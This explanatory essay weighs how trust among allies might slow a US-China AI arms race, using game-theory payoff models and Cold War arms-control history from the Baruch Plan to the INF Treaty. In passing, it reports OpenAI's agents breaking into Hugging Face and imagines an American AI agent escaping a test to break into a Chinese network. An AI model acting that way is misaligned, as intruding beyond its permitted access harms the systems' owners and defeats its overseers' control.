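# AI diplomacy among allies and the prevention of an AI arms race

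## How trust between states could slow an AI arms race

An AI arms race is a competition in which states speed up AI development or military use mainly because they fear that a rival will get ahead. The rivals are usually taken to be the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A government in a hurry may deploy systems it has not tested and refuse limits it would accept if it felt safe. AI diplomacy among allies is one proposed remedy. Friendly governments would first build trust among themselves, for instance by sharing tests or warnings of accidents, and then use that trust to reach an agreement with the rival. Whether this could work depends on how trust affects such a race and on how outsiders see an alliance whose members trust each other.

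Haste causes accidents. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under pressure from a funding deadline, rather than a foreign rival, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. In April 2000 that effect brought down an Osprey and killed 19 servicemembers. Among AI companies, the pressure comes from competitors. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

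### Whether the United States and China are in an arms race

Scholars of war define "arms race" more strictly than newspapers do. Michael Wallace, whose 1979 definition Scharre uses, reserved the term for states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast, at the same time, because of their rivalry. Spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 percent and sometimes by 20 or 25. Scharre found that military AI fell well short of this definition. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military can put the technology to use.

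Those figures are out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for a small office that tests autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request, $1.5 trillion, was 42 percent larger than that year's budget. Congress had yet to approve the money, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of it depended on a separate legislative manoeuvre. Still, growth on anything like this scale would be far outside Wallace's normal range. It would meet only half of his definition, because China's spending would also have to jump and rivalry would have to be the cause. Jules Hurst, the official who presented the budget, justified the drone money by citing drones' effect on the battlefield.

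Scharre prefers to call the two countries' situation a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond in kind. John Herz coined the phrase in 1950, and Robert Jervis gave it its standard analysis in 1978. This can happen even when neither side wants a fight. Scharre recounts that German interest in chemical weapons in the First World War grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas, and that both armies suffered from a weapon that gave neither much advantage. With military AI, the competition is over speed. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other feels it must do the same, and both lose some control over how a war escalates.

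American leaders believe they are in an AI race. The White House made "dominance in this global race" the primary goal of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with human aims. President Trump said on September 13, 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The Straits Times, *Five ways the US and China clash over AI*, 2026). A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

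The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that a lead is temporary unless the leader permanently disables its rival. A lead may also be very short, because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release itself showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage depends on factories and know-how.

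It is also unclear whether the United States and China are pursuing the same goal. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, observes that Washington measures leadership by computing power, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing measures it by how widely public services and industry use AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of the constraints on their industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies and investors with a stake in the idea of a race promoted it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

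Most of this concerns whether the race is worth winning, but governments can race even when there is nothing to win. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that when officials talk of a race, they help create the dilemma, because each country's investment then looks aggressive to the other. The American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how readily this happens. Within days, Senator Chuck Schumer was telling the Senate that people called DeepSeek the "Sputnik moment" for AI (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). As of late 2026, the situation is probably best described as a security dilemma in which at least one side has begun to request funding on the scale of an arms race.

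### What trust among allies might do

Theorists of the security dilemma use "trust" to mean one state's estimate of how likely another is to reciprocate its restraint rather than exploit it. States can trust each other in this sense without being friends or sharing a political system.

Trust between states covers three relations that are easily confused. The first is between allies, who may or may not trust each other to do such things as report accidents and maintain access to their best models. The second is between rivals, who face the starker question of whether the other would hold back if they did. The third is between an alliance and its rival. Beijing has to judge how a whole group of governments is likely to act, including whether Washington can speak for the rest and what they have agreed in private. The group has to agree on what would count as Chinese restraint. Trust can rise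 within an alliance while it falls between rivals, so success among allies is no evidence of success in the other two relations.

One way trust among allies could slow a race is by reducing the number of developers in it. An ally that doubts its access to American models has a reason to build its own, at great cost and under pressure to catch up. If it can rely on its partner, it can skip the duplicate project, leaving one fewer developer in a hurry. Concern about hurried developers also motivates formal models of racing teams.

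Allies who trust each other can also negotiate jointly. A limit that binds American laboratories but not British or Japanese ones would hardly reassure China, and allies who negotiate separately make it easier for a rival to play them off against each other. The basis for a common position may already exist. Turbov and colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found them converging on similar priorities without any grand negotiation. But those priorities are matters such as data protection and help for workers, and agreement on these is weak evidence about whether the same governments would agree to slow the development of a frontier model.

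Third, allies could work together on verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a state is keeping a commitment. Verification methods are hard to invent in the middle of a negotiation with an adversary. Allies can try them on each other first, when a failed inspection would cause little more than embarrassment. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use.

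Finally, a bloc with a comfortable lead in AI can pause to test a model without falling behind. The American AI company Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that they already have a substantial lead in computing power, which they mainly need to avoid squandering. An openly speculative blog post, *America First*, suggests that American laboratories could slow down together and keep their lead, because slower progress at the front would probably also slow the makers of open models elsewhere. This argument depends on followers learning from the leader, so it weakens as they become able to make discoveries of their own.

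### Why a stronger alliance may provoke its rival

The main objection is that sharing chips, tests and a negotiating position makes an alliance stronger, which frightens the states outside it. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* lists forming new alliances, along with building armaments and putting forces on alert, among the steps that lead other states to respond in kind.

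*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2003), by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, examines the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic to NATO. Strict entry conditions helped the alliance identify states that were serious about cooperating, which built trust within it, but the enlargement also caused fear in Russia. How much harm it did is still disputed, and a rival account gives more weight to Russia's sense of lost status and to Western air strikes.

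AI makes the problem worse partly because civilian and military AI are so closely entwined that they often work identically, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A shared allied computing centre for safety research would look to China much like one built for any other purpose. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks, to make military systems recognisable.

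The objection has limits. Scharre cites Charles Glaser's argument that making a rival less secure is sometimes sound policy because it can deter aggression. The harm comes from the rival's response, which depends on how much it stands to lose.

### The assurance game

An assurance game is a model in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to racing, but each restrains itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Suppose each of two states chooses between restraining its AI programme and racing. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to State A and the second is the payoff to State B.

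| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. The assumption is that a state racing alone gains an advantage but still risks accidents with systems it does not fully control. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither state gains by switching alone, although two racing states would both be better off if they stopped together.

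Let p be the probability, in A's estimate, that B will restrain. That number is A's trust in B. The expected payoffs are:

- Restraint: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p
- Racing: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/2. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is even slightly more likely than not to do the same.

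Restraint requires more trust when being overtaken is worse. If restraint against a racing rival has a payoff of −4, because the state that falls behind may never recover, then the expected payoff of restraint is 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4, and it beats racing only when p is above 5/6. Trust of 70 percent, which was ample before, now leads to a race, even though A is no more aggressive and B is no less reliable.

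In general, the threshold equals L / (L + G). L is what a state loses if it shows restraint while its rival races, compared with racing too. G is what it gains by matching its rival's restraint, compared with exploiting it. Both are 1 in the first example, and L rises to 5 in the second.

This model is based on Kydd's account of trust. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents that account with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one less than the corresponding payoff in the table, so the threshold is the same. Kydd adds that a state does not know whether its rival is benign or hostile. A benign rival has the preferences in the table, while a hostile one would rather exploit restraint than return it, and trust is the probability that the rival is benign. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that benign states can raise that probability with costly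 signals, which are acts that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating, if benign states are more willing than hostile ones to take risks for cooperation. In the model, two benign states can always do this, however suspicious they are at first, if they begin with small enough stakes.

When Yoder and Haynes had laboratory subjects play a two-round version of the game, cooperation changed with the stakes in the direction Kydd predicted, but the subjects cooperated much less than his model implies. Low initial trust also did lasting harm, which in theory it should not. Governments may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the results are a reason to treat 1/2 and 5/6 as the minimum trust needed and to expect real states to want more.

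### Verification and the effect of a lead

Verification can reduce the amount of trust a state needs. In the harsher case, where being overtaken has a payoff of −4, suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of catching a racing rival early enough for the other state to start racing too and receive 1. The expected payoff from restraint against a racing rival is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4), which is 0, and the threshold falls from 5/6 back to 1/2. At 90 percent it falls to 1/3. The threshold falls because the state has less to lose if it misjudges its rival, even though it trusts that rival no more than before. If both sides accept inspection, each also gains less by cheating, which lowers the threshold further.

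Reaching anything like 80 percent is difficult. Inspectors can count missiles, but progress in AI takes place in code, data and private computing clusters. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat, and that no comparable method can detect harm from an AI system before it happens. Counting chips or measuring electricity use is more practical, but it shows how large a programme is, not what it is for.

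Kreps argues that if uncertainty about rivals causes miscalculation, a fast and visible advance to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) might be safer than a slow and secretive one. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads developers to cut corners. Kreps's argument also assumes that governments could see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations, but a race gives them reason to hide that progress.

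The model also shows that an allied lead makes restraint easier for the allies but harder for their rival. Suppose that restraint against a racing rival initially has a payoff of −1 for each side, which puts both thresholds at 2/3. The allies then pool their chips and researchers. Their lead lets them survive being cheated, so their payoff in that event rises to 0 and their threshold falls to 1/2. The rival now faces the whole bloc and may be beaten for good if it restrains while the allies race, so its payoff in that event falls to −4 and its threshold rises to 5/6.

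Mutual restraint requires both sides to clear their thresholds. If the allies reason carefully, they will notice that their rival has become harder to reassure and is therefore more likely to race. Their own estimate of p should then fall, perhaps below the 1/2 they now need. In *The Race to What?*, the commentator Bauschard (2026) asks Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the United States to stay ahead, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Arbel and Tokson raise the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. The case for a lead is therefore strongest when the lead is modest, or when the allies pair it with something that reduces the rival's losses, such as mutual inspections.

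### When trust alone cannot help

The argument so far assumes that a state prefers mutual restraint to racing against a restrained rival. If the payoff for the latter rises from 2 to 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, compared with 3p for restraint, so racing is better by 1 whatever p is. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint will race, because it prefers 4 to 3.

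Changing the payoffs can help. Suppose that a state caught cheating in time gets 1, as in an open race, and one that escapes detection gets 4. If inspectors catch cheats with probability d, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once d exceeds 1/3. Reliable enough verification thus turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which trust matters again. Fear of punishment in later dealings can have a similar effect. A lead can have the opposite effect. If the allies come to believe that they could win outright, racing alone may look better to them than shared restraint, and their assurances will be less credible.

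Which of the two games the states are in therefore matters a great deal. The games differ in how a state would act if it were confident that its rival was holding back. In both, the best reply to a racing rival is to race, so the fact that states are racing does not show which game they are in.

Public evidence is mixed on whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. "Whoever wins AI, wins" sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, because it makes sole victory the prize. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same term to the companies, but the people it quotes seem to be describing an assurance game, in which each player would slow down if the others did, in this case because racing could be fatal even for the winner. After OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its chief executive,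 Sam Altman, said that the industry might have to pace development. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared a coming surge in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for developers to coordinate on slowing down. However, neither man speaks for a state, and The Straits Times judged that neither government wanted to slow down, even as their leaders continued a dialogue on AI.

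A government's conduct would be better evidence of its motives than its words. A government that slows down on learning that its rival is further behind than it feared was probably racing out of fear, while one that speeds up to press its advantage probably was not. Willingness to accept inspection is another clue. In an assurance game, a state wants its rival to see that it is holding back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would like to inspect without being inspected. This clue is imperfect, because even a well-meaning government may refuse inspection to protect its secrets from spies.

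The more seriously a government takes the risk of losing control of its own AI systems, the less it will expect to gain by racing alone. A bad enough accident could convince it that it would do better if both sides held back. In an interview carried by Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman expects the risk of rogue systems to be a problem that both countries share.

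### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces or technology. Arms control, by contrast, restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons. Fujimoto and Benz make the same distinction and suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control, since countries are still working out what they want from the technology.

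*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects proposals from a workshop of companies, officials and academics. They include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of what a model can do, marks that identify AI-generated content, and joint exercises in which experts from several countries attack a model to find its faults. Private companies would have to carry out many of these, because they build the models. Shoker and colleagues also see an opening for cooperation because safety research is partly separate from performance research, so a state can share a test for dangerous behaviour without handing over the means to build a stronger model.

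In the game, such measures mainly affect p. Suppose that an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network. A hotline call might persuade Beijing that nobody had sent the agent, and so keep the accident from sharply reducing trust. The call would not change how much a state would lose by being overtaken.

Confidence-building measures are usually voluntary, can start small and are easy to change or drop, which suits states that distrust each other too much for a treaty. Shoker and colleagues count this as an advantage. But it also limits what the measures can prove about a government's intentions, since one that plans to race can install a hotline as easily as one that does not. If a government would race even against a restrained rival, clearer communication will prevent some accidental crises but will not slow the race.

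## The United States and the Soviet Union, and when restraint was believed

A government that plans to race can still sign a treaty or install a hotline, so its rival needs a way to tell which promises to believe. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem throughout the Cold War. In 1946 they failed to agree on international control of the atomic bomb. In 1972 they signed a ban on biological weapons with no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. In 1987 they agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch.

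### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That March the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and experts, proposed giving a United Nations authority a monopoly on every atomic activity with a military use. The authority would own the world's uranium and the plants that processed it. It would spread those plants among several countries so that no state would be helpless if the arrangement collapsed. Checking compliance would be fairly simple, because any such plant under national control would itself be a violation.

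President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch made it stricter. His speech of June 14, 1946, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first renounce the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, then consider how to check compliance. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, neither side showed any willingness to compromise over the next six months.

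Each side proposed a sequence of steps that would have left the other exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would have learned Soviet secrets while giving up almost nothing and remaining free to walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium deposits. In his comparison, Washington wanted to see both cards before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's sequence was just as lopsided, because the United States would have scrapped its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was building some.

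A fairer sequence was hard to design. Rivals with similar programmes can open them to each other at the same time, as Argentina and Brazil later did, but in 1946 only the United States had the bomb. Any inspection thorough enough to find a secret Soviet bomb project would also have revealed its location to American bombers.

Moscow eventually accepted inspection in principle. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved, in November 1946, a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification, so the change may have been mostly for show. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he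 was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

The order of steps gave both governments a good reason to refuse, but Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that the plan would have failed anyway. On December 31, 1946, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the proposals there. Neither side had paused in the meantime. The United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech, and that summer it cut off even Britain, its wartime partner, from its atomic secrets.

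AI governance researchers tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), although some have revived the idea of international control. The nuclear comparison is imperfect because more bombs add little to a state's security once it can retaliate after any nuclear attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a state's power. If there is no such point, falling behind stays dangerous for longer, and a state needs more trust before it will hold back.

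### The Biological Weapons Convention

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and he asked for nothing in return. He could do this with little to lose and little trust in other countries because the United States would still have its nuclear weapons if one of them cheated.

Britain had already proposed a draft treaty that July, with inspections and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, seven or eight of which could start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an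 order.

The reasons are still unclear, because Russia keeps the relevant documents secret. Zilinskas (2016) gives part of the explanation in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists promoted the military uses of genetic engineering in order to bring the field into the country.

The United States also contradicted its own message. The FBI and the Army had been running a deception operation against Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement a double agent kept telling Moscow that America had a secret biological programme. The White House found out only in 1971. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not cause the decision to violate the treaty. However, the history he wrote with Zilinskas suggests that a false belief in American cheating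 led Soviet officials to make more anthrax (Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012)). Both could be true if the deception increased anthrax production within a programme that already had other causes.

An anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised Western suspicions, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Politburo papers prove that he knew about it. During the same months his government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors, so his honesty about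 missiles was evidently a poor guide to his honesty about biological weapons. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992, but negotiations over access to Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of them were still closed to outsiders.

### Costly signals

Signing the convention was weak evidence of restraint because a state that meant to cheat could sign as easily as one that did not. A signal of restraint is credible only if sending it hurts a hostile state more than an honest one. Inspections meet this condition because they inconvenience any government but can also expose a hidden programme.

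Bayes' rule determines how much a state's act should change a rival's trust in it. Let p be the rival's estimate, before the act, that the state is trustworthy. Let a be the share of trustworthy states that would perform the act, and b the share of hostile states that would. After the act, the rival's estimate should be pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose that p is 0.3, which is fairly deep suspicion.

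- A concession that 90 percent of trustworthy states and 10 percent of hostile ones would make: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 0.79
- A statement that 90 percent of trustworthy states and 80 percent of hostile ones would make: 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.56) ≈ 0.33

In the simplest assurance game, where restraint required trust above 1/2, the concession would be enough. In the harsher version, where the threshold was 5/6, it would fall just short, but a second equally revealing concession would raise the estimate to 0.97. It would take eight statements to raise the estimate above even 1/2, assuming each one provided new evidence, which a government repeating itself does not.

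A missing concession is informative too. If a state declines to do what 90 percent of trustworthy states would do and only 10 percent of hostile ones would, the estimated chance that it is trustworthy falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. In practice, nobody knows the percentages. When American officials argued about Gorbachev, they were largely arguing about b, the chance that a hostile Soviet leader would have done the same.

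### The dual-track decision

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any country in Western Europe. On December 12, 1979, ministers from the NATO countries except France agreed on a two-part response. NATO (1979) announced that it would station 108 American Pershing II launchers and 464 American cruise missiles in Europe. At the same time, the United States would offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides, provided the limits were equal and verifiable. As a further gesture, NATO would withdraw 1,000 older American warheads and count the 572 new ones within the reduced total.

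The United States was to negotiate alone, but a high-level committee of allies would follow the talks continuously and report to their ministers. The allies agreed on a position and then took it to the Soviet Union, which is close to what advocates of AI diplomacy among allies have in mind. NATO said it wanted to avert an arms race in Europe.

For several years the decision made the rivalry worse. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) explains that the Pershing II could reach Soviet targets in less than 15 minutes, which left almost no time to work out whether a warning was real. Gorbachev later called it "a pistol held to our head". NATO regarded the missiles as an answer to the SS-20, while Soviet planners saw a weapon suited to a surprise attack.

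Talks opened in November 1981. President Reagan proposed a "zero option", under which neither side would have any missiles of this type. NATO had not yet deployed its own, so Moscow would have had to give up existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of planned ones, and it refused. When West Germany's parliament approved deployment in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. NATO had gone ahead despite enormous street protests, but four years after it offered talks, Europe had more missiles and no negotiations were under way.

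### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. That summer he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. American officials replied that Moscow had just finished a round of tests and was giving up little. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and in 1986 he allowed a private group of American scientists to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Eighteen months without Soviet tests were better evidence of restraint than the original announcement, but they did not persuade Washington to stop.

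In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated this as pure propaganda, although Reagan welcomed it (National Security Archive, 2016). The officials' suspicion was reasonable, because a hostile leader could have made the same proposal without giving anything up.

In the Stockholm Document of September 1986, 35 states, including the two superpowers and nearly all of Europe, agreed to give 42 days' notice of any military exercise involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. A state that suspected an unannounced exercise could demand an inspection, which the host could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. The agreement did not limit anyone's forces, and confidence-building measures of this kind usually prove little about intentions. This one revealed more because the Soviet Union had always treated foreign inspectors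 as spies, and by admitting them it gave up some of the secrecy that a surprise attack would need. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

By then the main obstacle to a missile treaty was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, he insisted on a single package in which every reduction depended on limits to SDI. Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that the package's real purpose was to kill the shield.

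Some of the pressure to drop this linkage came through Track Two, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials. In early February 1987 a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, visited Moscow. Its members, who included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, told their hosts that there would be no progress unless the two sides negotiated the issues separately. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) record the Soviet response. On February 25 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote a long memorandum on the visit. He argued that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, that only a major initiative would get the administration to negotiate, and that separating the issues would not harm Soviet security. He added that it would distract Europeans from the end of the test moratorium.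 The Politburo agreed to separate the missile talks from SDI on February 26, the day that Soviet testing resumed.

The memorandum complicates the idea of a costly signal, because Yakovlev recommended the concession partly on the grounds that it gave up less than it appeared to. Gorbachev made a more painful concession in April, when he agreed in a meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz to include the SS-23. The Soviets put this modern missile's range at only 400 kilometres, below the treaty's eventual minimum of 500. The Soviet Union had to destroy 239 of them, and its military never forgave him. Two days after the meeting, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty", because Shultz had been interested only in extracting concessions.

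Part of the problem was that Shultz could not speak for NATO. Gorbachev had offered to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well as intermediate ones, but Shultz had no mandate to accept until NATO's members had debated the idea, which took until June. Then West Germany's own Pershing missiles, which carried American warheads, became the obstacle. Washington refused on principle to negotiate about an ally's weapons. The Soviets had reason to be suspicious, because the Pentagon had suggested converting its Pershing IIs to a shorter range and giving them to the West Germans. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the matter in August by promising to scrap West Germany's missiles once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

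### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These were a small fraction of the two arsenals, but neither country had before agreed to give up an entire category of nuclear weapon.

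In March 1987, American negotiators proposed inspections at "any time and place", and to their surprise the Soviet side accepted and offered to go further. Inspections began in July 1988 at 130 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and at 31 in the United States and five Western European countries. By June 1994, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans had carried out 749 inspections and the Soviet and Russian teams 554. Inspectors also kept a permanent watch at missile plants in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviet change of mind on inspection had come to symbolize new trust between the two countries.

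### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for getting two suspicious rivals out of an arms race, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small concession in advance, explains that it is part of a deliberate effort to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in its own way. It carries out the step on schedule whether the other side has promised anything or not, and continues making concessions for a while even if the rival does not respond. Each step should be easy to verify and too small to endanger the country's ability to retaliate. If the rival responds, the steps get larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the first side resists firmly and then resumes its concessions.

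Small steps are safe, but a hostile state can copy them without giving up much. Suppose that 90 percent of trustworthy states and 70 percent of hostile ones would take a given step. If the estimated probability that a state is trustworthy starts at 0.3, one step raises it only to about 0.36, and it takes ten steps to pass 5/6. Osgood's insistence on continuing without a reply therefore makes sense, since a hostile state would probably lose patience before the tenth step.

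Events supported Osgood's advice on how to start reducing tensions more than his account of what would follow. The test moratorium fits GRIT well. Gorbachev announced it in advance, invited a response without demanding one, and kept it up for a year and a half in a way that seismometers could verify. But the United States never reciprocated, so the spiral of matching concessions that Osgood hoped for did not begin. Progress came instead from the Stockholm Document and the INF Treaty, negotiated agreements with obligations on each side. The concessions that moved the missile talks were also larger than Osgood recommended.

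### Why the agreement succeeded

Many people credit allied pressure. ENRS's *NATO's double-track decision* even calls NATO's decision the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union as a superpower. The narrower claim that NATO would have had little to trade without the Pershing IIs is easier to defend. The Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the missiles they feared most. However, NATO was applying the same pressure in 1983, when Moscow responded by leaving the talks. By 1987, the Soviet Union faced the same missiles but had a different leader.

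Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that scholars have neglected the economic incentives behind Soviet policy. Economic stagnation certainly made confrontation harder to afford, but it does not explain the choices of February 1987 very well, because Yakovlev based his case on American politics and European opinion, and the biological weapons programme continued despite the same stagnation.

Economic decline also makes concessions harder to interpret. If hostile leaders short of money would make a given concession 60 percent of the time instead of 10, seeing it raises the estimated probability that the leaders are not hostile from 30 percent to only 39 percent. A sceptic in Washington could therefore accept that every Soviet concession was real and still think Moscow was buying time to recover.

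Those who emphasise reassurance consider it most important that Gorbachev did what a hostile leader would not have done. Kydd applied his theory of costly signals to this case, and Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, describes the end of the Cold War as a story of growing trust. *Getting Your Message Across*, a study of nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, adds that foreign leaders believe a signal when they can see that its sender is risking his position at home. Gorbachev's quarrel with the generals over the SS-23 fits that description.

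Still, the treaty required only moderate trust. The banned missiles could not reach the American mainland from the Soviet Union, inspectors would be on site to catch cheating, and the United States kept its long-range arsenal. In September 1987 Reagan still refused to soften his position on strategic weapons or SDI. Some of the strongest signals came after the signing, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the Soviet announcement in December 1988 of a cut of 500,000 troops.

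The friendship between the two leaders probably mattered more on the American side. Reagan overruled his defence secretary, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads, and by his own account appealed privately to Kohl about the German Pershings. Gorbachev was less sentimental. In a Politburo discussion about untying the package, he accused Reagan of playing a political game to protect SDI, according to National Security Archive notes.

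On this evidence, NATO's missiles and economic strain gave Gorbachev reasons to want an agreement, while his concessions and his openness to inspection made one acceptable in Washington. A single case cannot show how much each contributed. But allied firmness was not enough by itself, because NATO had tried it for more than five years without an agreement before Gorbachev took power.

### The end of the treaty

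The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended on May 31, 2001, as the treaty had provided (State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001)). According to the United States, Russia began secretly developing a banned cruise missile within a few years. The United States made the accusation public in July 2014, and Russia denied it. Inspectors might have missed the new missile even if they had stayed, because their rights covered mainly the sites and missile types declared in the 1980s.

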